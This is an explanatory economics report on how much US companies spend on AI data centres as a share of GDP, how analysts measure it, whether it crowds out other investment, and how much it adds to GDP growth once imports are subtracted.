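# AI data centre spending as a share of GDP, and whether it crowds out more useful investment

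## What the spending buys and what the claim says

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, most of it on data centres for artificial intelligence. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Economists are debating whether the same money, workers, electricity and chips would do more good elsewhere.

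### Who builds AI data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Companies have used data centres for decades to store files, host websites and run business software. AI data centres rely mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and builders pack thousands of them close together. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the power draw of a traditional rack, or cabinet, of servers at 5 to 10 kilowatts and that of a current AI rack at well above 100. Many older data centres cannot carry such loads without extensive rebuilding. A campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

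Most of the demand comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. They use some of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, get computing through agreements with hyperscalers. In the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh gives as a reason that neither developer has a public credit rating or could support borrowing on this scale alone.

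Hyperscalers used to own most of their data centres, but many now lease some from specialist developers, who raise money from infrastructure funds, banks and private lenders. The landlord usually provides the building and the energy supply, and the tenant owns the computers inside, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is one example. Its developer, Related Digital, first estimated the cost at $7 billion in 2025 and announced financing for a $16 billion project in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*).

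The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that hyperscalers' published capex could increasingly understate what the country is building, because it leaves out what landlords spend on data centres that hyperscalers lease. The figures also include spending unrelated to AI, which inflates them as a measure of AI investment.

### What a campus costs

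Van Nieuwerburgh estimated in September 2026 that a campus drawing one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would cost about $41 billion. The figure is scaled up from a representative 200-megawatt campus for training AI models.

| Component | 200-megawatt campus | One-gigawatt campus | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Building, cooling and electrical systems | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
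| Substations, power lines and grid connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

The building figure is 200 megawatts multiplied by $11 million per megawatt. Of every 1.2 watts the campus draws, one runs computers and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads, so about 167 megawatts reach the computers. At 142 kilowatts a rack, that is enough for about 1,170 racks. According to slides from Columbia Business School, 70% of the $5.6 billion goes to GPU servers, 15% to the network that links them, 7% to data storage, and the rest to control computers, racks and assembly. GPU servers therefore account for nearly half the cost of the whole campus.

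Other estimates differ on the proportions but give a broadly similar picture. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, use a rule of thumb from the consultancy McKinsey that one quarter of the spending goes on the building and three quarters on the equipment. Alphabet told investors that servers and networking took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Princeton centre puts computing at only half of the national total because it counts a good deal of new power capacity. Newer chips increase the cost. Foxconn, a large manufacturer of AI servers, expects data centres using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion a gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

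The breakdown also helps interpret the headline costs of single projects. Meta's Hyperion campus has a published cost of about $30 billion for two gigawatts, or $15 billion a gigawatt. That is far below $41 billion but close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for building and power alone, so the published figure probably leaves out most of the computers.

### Equipment that lasts a few years

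Alphabet writes off servers and networking equipment over a useful life of about six years, and data centres over seven to 40 years. Over six years, the $28 billion of computing equipment in a one-gigawatt campus loses about $4.7 billion of value a year. Over 25 years, an assumption within Alphabet's range, the $13 billion of building and power loses about $0.5 billion a year. Computing equipment therefore accounts for two thirds of the purchase price and nine tenths of the yearly loss in value.

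AI spending is less sensitive to interest rates because the equipment has a short life. Krugman (2026) uses this point in *AI Versus Everything Else* to explain why the boom has continued while borrowing costs rose. If funders want 5% a year, a $100 server that lasts six years must earn $21.67 in its first year, made up of $16.67 to cover wear and $5 for the funders. This yearly sum is called the capital charge. For a $100 building that lasts 40 years, it is $7.50, made up of $2.50 for wear and $5 for the funders. If funders raise their demand to 6%, the server's charge rises by less than 5% and the building's by 13%. Higher interest rates can therefore stop a block of flats from being built while barely slowing orders for GPUs.

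The equipment's short life also means that less would remain useful if demand for AI fell short. A railway that loses its shareholders' money still leaves track that another company can use for decades. An AI data centre would leave mostly the building and the grid connection, which make up about a third of the spending, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that rising power density may make even the buildings costly to adapt.

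### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread sold to a shopper counts, but the flour in it is not counted separately. Fixed investment is the part of GDP spent on new buildings, equipment, software and research, so it includes a data centre's building, servers and software. It does not include buying shares in a chip company, which only transfers ownership of something that already exists.

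The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, counts replacements of worn-out assets as investment, along with additions to the stock (*Private Fixed Investment*, 2019). A company that keeps $28 billion of equipment in service, and whose equipment lasts six years, has to buy about $4.7 billion of it every year to keep the stock the same size, and all of that counts as investment. A country could therefore report very high AI investment for years while its stock of computers hardly grew.

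Crowding out usually means that government borrowing reduces private investment. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, extends the term to AI. This report uses it in the same sense, to mean that AI investment reduces other investment by making borrowing more expensive or making workers, power and parts scarcer. For example, a baker might shelve plans for a second shop because AI investment has raised the interest rate on a loan from 7% to 9%, or because every electrician in the county is working on a data centre.

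The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If an electrician spends a year on a data centre and would otherwise have wired 50 flats, the opportunity cost is the value of that wiring, whatever the data centre paid in wages. If the electrician would otherwise have been out of work, the opportunity cost is close to zero.

An investment's private return is what it earns for its owner. Its social return is what it yields for everyone, including gains the owner is not paid for and harms the owner is not charged for. The failed railway may have had a good social return despite a poor private one, because farmers along the line could sell their grain in distant cities. A profitable data centre that pushes up its neighbours' electricity bills has a social return lower than its private return, unless its users gain more than they pay.

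### When new spending displaces old

Whether AI investment crowds out other investment depends heavily on the state of the economy. By definition, a country's investment equals what its households, companies and governments save, plus what it borrows from abroad. If AI investment rises by $100 billion, then other investment must fall, saving must rise, or foreign borrowing must rise, by a combined $100 billion. The state of the economy determines how much each of the three changes.

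In a slump the extra saving comes fairly easily. A developer hires builders who had no work, the builders spend part of their wages and save part, and shops and factories with more customers may expand. Other investment can then rise alongside the new spending, which economists call crowding in. Krugman makes this argument about government deficits after the 2008 financial crisis, and he thinks worries about crowding out in that period were misplaced.

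Near full employment, builders already have jobs, so a developer must outbid another employer to hire them. Similarly, a borrower who wants more of a limited pool of savings must pay more interest. Other investment may fall as a result, but households may instead put off holidays and new cars, or imports may fill the gap. Krugman places the United States in this condition in October 2026, with relatively low unemployment and elevated inflation.

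A technology boom does not always crowd out other investment. Technology investment also surged in the 1990s, and Krugman's own chart shows other investment rising with it as a share of GDP. He attributes this to large inflows of foreign money, which in effect financed the boom, and he sees no such surge now. Much of his argument depends on that observation about foreign money, which a reader can dispute while accepting the theory.

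National averages can also hide shortages in particular markets. An economy with idle workers overall can still be short of high-voltage electricians, transformers or memory chips, and in those markets a new buyer displaces an existing one straight away.

### The claim in four parts

Versions of the criticism go back at least to August 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the economist Neil Dutta, weighing the boom against the costs it imposed on other parts of the economy, was not convinced that it was a net positive. In June 2026 West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that AI was pulling capital away from other potentially productive sectors, manufacturing among them. Krugman's version is the bluntest: data centres are "crowding out investment in everything else in the economy". Statements like these run together four claims that need separate evidence:

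1. The spending is large compared with the economy.
2. It displaces other investment.
3. It earns too little to justify its cost.
4. The investment that it displaces was worth more.

AI investment can be large without displacing much other investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarises an August 2026 note in which Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment at about $600 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. They find that it has displaced some other technology spending and other construction, but think the usual talk of crowding out is exaggerated. They estimate that AI has reduced other investment by perhaps $10 billion through higher borrowing costs. The size of AI investment is also debatable. Aldasoro and colleagues, using data up to mid-2025, put the rise in AI-related investment at around 1% of GDP, half the rise in technology investment during the 1990s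 boom. Van Nieuwerburgh projects an average of 3.6% of GDP for 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or the interstate highways took.

The claim that AI displaces other investment is consistent with AI being profitable, and profit may be the reason for the displacement. The Goldman economists found that gross margins on data centre construction were more than twice those on projects outside technology, and contractors moved to the more profitable work.

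Poor earnings from AI data centres would not show that other investments would have been more useful. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capital spending. Even if the profits never came, the public might still come out ahead, as it did with some railways, if users got cheap and useful AI at the shareholders' expense. The investment that AI displaced might also have been worth little, such as another office tower in a city that already had too many.

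The critics do not need the third claim to make their case. AI could be very profitable for its owners and still be the worse use of the resources, if part of the profit came from taxpayers or from costs that fall on other people. Krugman says the tax code in effect subsidises the boom. The critics do need to show that AI spending displaces other investment, and to compare the social returns of the two.

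A comparison between AI and other investment should cover only the investment that AI displaced. Critics and defenders alike tend to compare the whole AI budget with the schools, houses or power lines it could have bought, which is a mistake. If $600 billion of AI investment displaces $100 billion of housing and factories, and the displaced projects would have yielded society 8% a year while AI yields 5%, the loss from the swap is 3% of $100 billion, or $3 billion a year. The other $500 billion also has costs, in lower household consumption or debts owed abroad, but it doesn't displace any housing or factories.

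## Measuring AI investment as a share of GDP

Published figures for US AI investment in 2026 run from 0.8% of GDP to well over 2%. The figures vary mainly because analysts differ on how to treat spending abroad, whose spending to count, how much of it would have happened without AI, and which months to measure.

The share should be calculated with GDP in current dollars, not adjusted for inflation, because the spending figures are also in the prices companies paid. Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series, gives $31.9 trillion for the first quarter of 2026 and $32.6 trillion for the second. Both are annual rates, the quarter's total multiplied by four. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of current-dollar growth from 5.6% to 6.2% a year, which puts GDP at about $33.1 trillion.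 If GDP grows at a similar pace in the fourth quarter, it will be about $32.8 trillion for the year, and 1% of it will be about $330 billion.

### What the companies report

The largest figures come from company accounts. Fitzgerald adds up the quarterly spending of four hyperscalers and the forecasts they give investors.

| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
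|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. The companies' statements match the table. Alphabet told investors that it had spent $51.4 billion and kept its forecast range for the year, and Amazon repeated its forecast of about $220 billion.

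Amazon's forecast covers cash spending, but Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon also includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. The quarterly figures are therefore not directly comparable with the companies' guidance. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To reach their guidance ranges, Alphabet and Meta would have to spend $112–132 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $86 billion in the third. For the four-company total to match the guidance, Amazon and Microsoft could then spend only about $93 billion, a quarter less than the $124 billion they spent in the third quarter. That is unlikely, because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If Amazon and Microsoft only repeat their third quarter, the four-company total for 2026, with finance leases, comes to $750–770 billion.

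The midpoint of the guidance, $730 billion, is 2.2% of US GDP. This is an imperfect measure of American AI investment, partly because it includes sites abroad and non-AI spending. The non-AI part is large at Amazon, where the cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. The rest went to other businesses, including shops and deliveries. Soto and colleagues point out that capex also includes land, which GDP leaves out because nobody produced it that year.

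The landlords' spending that capex leaves out can also be large. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its partners will pay for the other 80%, nearly $33 billion, and Meta will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. None of the partners' money appears in Meta's capex during construction.

### What the national statistics show

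The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists estimate AI investment by combining existing categories. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* places data centre buildings and their power supply under non-residential structures, servers and cooling systems under equipment, and software under intangible investment.

Juniewicz's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), has three parts. For buildings, Juniewicz uses the Census Bureau's figures on data centre construction. For computers, Juniewicz starts with all business spending on computers and related equipment, including office laptops, extends the 2015–2022 trend in its share of GDP to the present, and counts only spending above that trend as AI.

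The official category for network equipment mixes data centre switches with telephone gear, so Epoch AI instead works from the sales of two manufacturers, Arista and Nvidia. It uses Arista's sales and market share to estimate a world market of about $36 billion a year for data centre switches of the common Ethernet type, and assigns 70% of that, or $25 billion, to the United States. That is less than 0.1% of GDP, so even a large error would barely change the total.

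The three pieces came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or $255 billion at an annual rate. All computing infrastructure, including the ordinary spending, came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives 1.4% for the same total.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman applies much the same method to later data. He finds that spending above trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter and was on track for 1.6% by the end of the year. Before subtracting the trend, he puts total spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. His measure is slightly broader than Epoch's because it includes all communications equipment, but much of the gap between 0.8% and 1.3% comes from half a year of very fast growth.

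Subtracting a trend is a rough way to isolate AI spending. Soto and colleagues warn that it becomes less reliable with time, as other changes build up in the data. If offices replace their laptops early, or pay more for them because memory chips are scarce, the measured AI share rises. Epoch acknowledges that the method could also understate AI spending, because companies may be cutting their ordinary computer budgets to pay for AI. In the method's favour, Epoch finds that growth in the computer category since mid-2023 closely tracks both net imports of GPUs and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

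Some estimates use categories that fit AI badly. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, complained that the usual "AI-related" categories included medical equipment and office supplies but left out data centre buildings, research and the power grid, according to *AI clouds up the economic dashboard*, a Reuters column published in The Star in November 2025. The broadest estimates include all software. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* counts more than $1 trillion a year, about 3.5% of GDP, but over $750 billion of that is software of every kind, of which only a part, though a growing one, concerns AI.

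National statistics also leave out some spending that a broad view of AI would include. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* reports that Goldman Sachs economists think companies spend about as much on reorganising their work around AI and building software for it as they do on hardware. Company accounts usually record this spending as running costs. Counting it would roughly double the total, but it is mostly staff time, and few of the arguments about electricians, chips and power apply to it.

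### How Goldman Sachs adjusts company capex

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts with $794 billion, the average of analysts' capex forecasts for the American hyperscalers. Goldman's economists subtract what those companies spent in 2022, because they think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then add spending by other listed companies, important private companies and foreign companies. Where possible, they exclude finance leases, because the owner of a leased server may already have counted it as capex. Finally, they use the locations of announced projects to work out where the money is spent.

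*8000亿资本开支不是顶* (卜, 2026), a Chinese account of the same study, reports that the hyperscalers were already spending over $150 billion a year before the boom, and that about 70% of their capital spending now goes to projects in the United States, 15% to Asia and 9% to Europe.

The result is $1.02 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. The US figure is 1.8% of US GDP, close to the 2% that Axios reported from two other Goldman economists.

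Goldman checked the total in two other ways. One compares the gross profits of companies supplying the build-out with the forecasts analysts made in 2022, and gives $1.06 trillion worldwide. The other uses the national accounts. By May 2026, American spending on AI-related hardware was running $463 billion a year above its 2022 level, and AI-related research and intellectual property added about $100 billion, for a total of just under $600 billion. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because all three approaches attribute growth since 2022 to AI.

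In 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated AI spending by scaling up from Nvidia's sales, an older shortcut whose results still circulate. GPU servers make up nearly half the cost of a data centre campus, so each dollar spent on them implies about two dollars of total investment. The method is quick, but Nvidia sells worldwide, and many data centres run on other chips, such as those Alphabet designs for itself.

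### From $730 billion to the lower figures

We can convert the companies' figure into the economists' figures using Goldman's percentages. The table applies the same steps to three periods. The first-quarter figure comes from Fitzgerald's totals, by which the four companies spent about $133 billion, or $530 billion at an annual rate.

| | First quarter 2026, annual rate | Third quarter 2026, annual rate | Whole of 2026 (guidance) |
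|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex, worldwide | $530 billion | $840 billion | $730 billion |
| Part spent in the US (70%) | $371 billion | $588 billion | $511 billion |
| After deducting the US part of 2022 capex ($105 billion) | $266 billion | $483 billion | $406 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Goldman's full-year figure of $581 billion is $175 billion more than the $406 billion in the table. Most of the difference is spending by builders outside the four companies: Oracle, private AI companies, smaller cloud providers and foreign firms with American sites. A little is because analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend more than their guidance.

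The table's first-quarter figure matches Epoch's 0.8%, and its third-quarter figure is slightly above Furman's 1.3%. The close match is partly luck. Epoch and Furman use national statistics, which cover every builder in the country, so their estimates should be higher than a total for four companies. Since they aren't, official statistics must be recording less of the hyperscalers' spending than the hyperscalers report. Land and leases are two likely reasons. Amazon's capex, for example, can include a leased building that its owner put up a year earlier. The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. A steady 0.7% of GDP was worth about $180 billion in 2022 and $220 billion in early 2026, so a deduction that grows with the economy removes more than one fixed in 2022 dollars.

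Deducting 2022 capex removes the upkeep of the pre-AI stock, but every method still counts the replacement of worn-out AI servers as new AI investment. Goldman's methods suggest that the world will have invested $1.8 trillion in AI since 2022 by the end of 2026, and that an average of about $1.3 trillion of that will have been in place during 2026. If computers last six years and buildings 25, that stock loses about $165 billion of value in a year. About a sixth of 2026 investment therefore only offsets this loss, and the fraction will rise as the stock ages.

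The right figure depends on the question. For estimating what AI takes from the rest of the American economy, the sensible range for 2026 is 1.3% to 1.8% of GDP, or roughly $430–580 billion, with Furman's estimate at the lower end and Goldman's at the upper. Epoch's 0.8% was a fair estimate for the first quarter but is now out of date. For questions about borrowing, worldwide capex is more useful, because a company pays for a data centre in Ireland out of the same funds as one in Ohio. Comparisons with earlier booms need to measure both booms in the same way. If the figure for telecoms in the 1990s covers everything that sector built, the comparable figure today is Furman's 2.5%, which does not deduct the trend.

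### Projections

Goldman's August forecast put AI investment at 1.8% of US GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The bank has tended to raise its forecasts. investingLive's *Why Goldman Sachs says AI spending is sustainable* (2025) reported an earlier forecast of about 1% in 2025 and 2% to 2.5% in 2027 and 2028. The August forecast also put worldwide AI investment at 1.3% of world GDP in 2027, or about $1.5 trillion. By November the bank expected $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

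Goldman extrapolates from its capex estimates, so its projection will be too high if companies cannot carry out their plans or decide not to. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The assumption that all capex growth since 2022 is due to AI also becomes less plausible each year, since spending on ordinary cloud computing would have grown too.

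*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, gives a higher figure. It reports that analysts expect hyperscaler capex of roughly 3% of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. The five largest hyperscalers spent a little over $400 billion worldwide in 2025, and US GDP was $30.9 trillion, so the 1.4% is evidently worldwide capex divided by US GDP. If 70% of the spending is in the United States, Slok's 3.1% for 2027 becomes 2.2%, or about 1.9% after deducting the 2022 level. Including other builders would bring the figure back towards Goldman's 2.5%.

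Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is the highest, averaging 3.63% of GDP a year over 2025–2032, or $10.3 trillion. It adds up planned projects instead of extrapolating from company budgets. The paper assumes that 183 gigawatts of American capacity will open by 2032, which costs $7.5 trillion at $41 billion a gigawatt. The other $2.8 trillion is spent before 2033 on a further 118 gigawatts that will open later. The March 2026 draft used the same cost per gigawatt, assumed 200 gigawatts of announced and planned projects, and arrived at 2.8% of GDP. The increase therefore comes from the campuses furthest in the future, whose plans are the least firm.

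An average that starts in 2025 also requires much higher investment in later years. If AI investment was 1% of GDP in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026, the remaining six years must average 4.4%. If Goldman is also right about 2027 and 2028, the last four must average 5.2%. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all data centres, not only the part above trend, so the early shares should be somewhat higher on that basis. But even at 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, the remaining years would have to average 4%.

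The projection could be too high if developers do not build what they announce. The March draft counted only 36 gigawatts under construction, a fifth of the 183, and about 50 already installed. Companies can abandon a planned campus cheaply before they order the chips, and grid connections and permits can take several years. The projection could be too low because it multiplies new capacity by its cost, which leaves out replacements for servers that wear out before 2032. Newer chips may also raise the cost per gigawatt, as Foxconn's estimate of up to $47 billion suggests.

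### Other countries

The United States spends more than three times as large a share of its GDP on AI data centres as the rest of the world does. Goldman's figure of $1.02 trillion for AI investment is 0.9% of world GDP, which implies a world economy of about $113 trillion. Excluding the United States leaves $438 billion of AI investment in economies worth about $80 trillion, or 0.5% of their GDP.

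Figures for single countries are much rougher. Goldman attributes about $71 billion of the American hyperscalers' 2026 capex to Europe and about $119 billion to Asia. The European Union's economy is roughly two thirds the size of America's, so $71 billion would be about 0.3% of EU GDP. That figure leaves out spending by European builders and includes ordinary cloud spending and sites outside the EU, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

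If Goldman's figures include the main Chinese builders, AI investment in China is at most about 1.2% of the country's GDP and probably well below 1%. Subtracting the American hyperscalers' AI spending abroad, about $190 billion, from the $438 billion leaves some $245 billion for everyone else outside the United States. That would be about 1.2% of China's GDP if all of it were Chinese, but Korean, Taiwanese, Gulf and other builders account for some of it. The size of individual sites also suggests that China's share is low. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

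Estimates of the American share of world AI investment vary with the method. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reports that the research firm TS Lombard gives the United States over 80% of an $800 billion world total. On Goldman's figures the share is 57%. TS Lombard's estimate leaves at most $160 billion for all other countries, which is less than American hyperscalers alone spend abroad on Goldman's split, so TS Lombard probably assigns spending by the company's nationality rather than the site's location. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate that the United States has over 40% of the world's data centre capacity, ahead of Asia-Pacific and far ahead of Europe, but capacity includes centres built long before the boom.

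### Common errors

The most common mistake is to divide worldwide spending by US GDP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion this year, "or about 2 percent of U.S. GDP". The arithmetic is right, but this compares the budgets of global companies with the output of one country. If 70% of the money is spent in the US, the domestic part would be about 1.4% of GDP. The 2% figure is close to Goldman's estimate only because it wrongly includes foreign sites and leaves out other American builders, and these two errors roughly cancel out.

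Headlines also report planned spending as if it had already happened. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together they are more than five times what it will spend on capex in 2026. The commitments run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, so only a fraction belongs in any one year's GDP.

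Comparing one quarter's spending with a full year's GDP gives only a quarter of the true share. The four hyperscalers spent $210 billion in the third quarter, which is 0.6% of annual GDP, but their spending at an annual rate was $840 billion. That equals Furman's total for American data centres, computers and communications equipment only by coincidence, because the hyperscalers' figure covers four companies' spending worldwide and Furman's covers all companies' spending in the United States.

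Adding up sales and capex across the whole supply chain counts the same equipment more than once. For example, Microsoft's capex already includes the GPUs it buys from Nvidia, so Nvidia's sales of those GPUs should not be added to it.

Inflation-adjusted figures are unsuitable for calculating AI investment as a share of GDP. Statisticians count a faster chip at the same price as more investment, so "real" spending on computers grows faster than the dollars companies pay. Building costs have risen, so real spending on construction grows more slowly than the dollars spent. Dividing investment in current dollars by GDP in current dollars avoids both problems.

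## How much of GDP growth comes from AI investment

In July 2025 the investment research firm Renaissance Macro Research calculated that AI spending had added more to US growth that year than consumer spending had, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*. Consumer spending is about two thirds of GDP, while the equipment and software that the firm counted as AI came to about 4%. AI spending could still contribute more because growth depends on how fast spending changes, and AI spending was rising much faster than consumer spending. But the comparison leaves out imports, which change the answer a great deal.

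### From a share of GDP to a share of growth

GDP is the sum of several kinds of spending, less imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Suppose AI investment is 2% of GDP and grows by 50% in a year, while the other 98% of the economy grows by 1%. AI investment contributes 1 percentage point and everything else contributes 0.98, so AI investment supplies about half of the growth.

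This calculation uses the share in current dollars but the growth rate after inflation. The difference matters now because computer prices are rising after decades of decline. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) puts the increase at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies' spending on computers therefore grew faster than the inflation-adjusted investment that counts towards GDP growth.

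AI investment adds to GDP growth only in years when it rises. If it rises from $400 billion to $600 billion in a $30 trillion economy, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to that year's growth. If it stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds zero, and if it then drops back to $400 billion, it subtracts 0.7. This is why Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, expects the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 while AI investment keeps rising (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak*). Reports often confuse the boost to growth with the level of investment. *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026) reports that Goldman predicts hyperscaler capex will start falling as a share of GDP after the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the bank's forecasts of rising AI investment through 2027.

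### Why imported servers add nothing

GDP measures what a country produces, so its formula subtracts imports to remove the foreign goods included in consumption, investment and government spending. The table shows how three purchases affect American GDP. The third is the one-gigawatt campus costed earlier, with the simplifying assumption that all its computing equipment is imported and everything else is American.

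| | Imported servers | Data centre building, local workers and materials | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 billion | +$100 billion | +$41 billion |
| Imports | −$100 billion | 0 | −$28 billion |
| GDP | 0 | +$100 billion | +$13 billion |

So the campus adds less than a third of its price to GDP. The real fraction will differ, because some server assembly happens in the United States and some cooling and electrical equipment is imported.

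Subtracting imports when calculating GDP does not mean that they make the economy smaller. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made this mistake in November. Its article *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at Euler that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. If companies had not bought the equipment, investment would have added about 1.5 points less to growth, and GDP would have been about the same.

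The delay between importing equipment and installing it can also mislead analysts. A server that is imported in June and stored in a warehouse raises imports and inventories (stocks of unsold or unused goods, which count as investment). When a company installs it in September, inventories fall and equipment investment rises. GDP does not change in either month, but an analyst who compares imports only with equipment investment will see a loss in the second quarter and a gain in the third.

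Official investment figures may also miss some imported chips. Suppose American companies import $100 billion of chips and servers, but the investment figures count only $70 billion because some of the chips look like parts for other products. Measured GDP is then $30 billion too low. Goldman's economists think semiconductor investment is undercounted in this way, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). They expect annualised spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise from over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later, an increase of up to 1.5% of GDP. Yet they expect this spending to add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.6 if the missing semiconductor investment is included.

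### The claim that AI supplied nearly all growth in early 2025

The best-known figure is Furman's September 2025 calculation that investment in information processing equipment and software supplied 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% without those categories. Furman's arithmetic was correct for the data available then, but the data have since changed, and the figure does not subtract imports.

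*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, provides the fullest check. It takes the same broad category of technology investment and subtracts imports of technology products, especially computers and parts. Those imports were worth more than half of all investment in information processing equipment, and the servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. The paper then repeats the calculation from the production side, adding up growth in value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs) in the computer, data processing and computer services industries.

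The table sets their results beside Furman's. Growth and contributions are averages of the two quarters, at annual rates.

| Measure, first half of 2025 | Points of growth from technology | GDP growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, before subtracting imports | 1.5 | 1.6% | 92% |
| Same categories, investment data from the end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.6% | about 70% |
| Same, with GDP growth as revised by November 2026 | 1.1 | about 2% | just over half |
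| Carpinelli and colleagues, net of imports | 0.45 | 1.6% | about 30% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, value added | 0.6 | 1.6% | nearly 40% |

The second row multiplies the categories' 4% share of GDP by their average growth rate, which was 36% in the first quarter and 20% in the second. The result matches JP Morgan's estimate of 1.1 points, and the investment bank Evercore ISI also arrived at 70% before subtracting imports. The third row uses the revised growth rates of 0.1% and 4% reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), and assumes that later revisions left technology investment roughly unchanged. The revisions alone reduce Furman's share from nearly all of growth to about half, because a small revision to total growth changes the share a lot when growth is low.

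Even the net figures include spending unrelated to AI. Software spending is about three times as large as spending on computers, and much of it is unrelated to data centres. Investment in computers grew at annual rates of 122.4% and 50.3% in the first two quarters of 2025, on the first estimates, but the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington thought companies were probably buying some computers early to get ahead of tariffs.

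Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology, after subtracting imports, contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. They describe this as around 20% of growth, though the quarterly figures add up to closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points. Renaissance Macro's claim was about right for the first half before subtracting technology imports, when technology averaged 1.1 points and consumer spending 1.05, but wrong after subtracting them. A fair comparison would also subtract imported clothes and phones from consumption, which would narrow the gap again.

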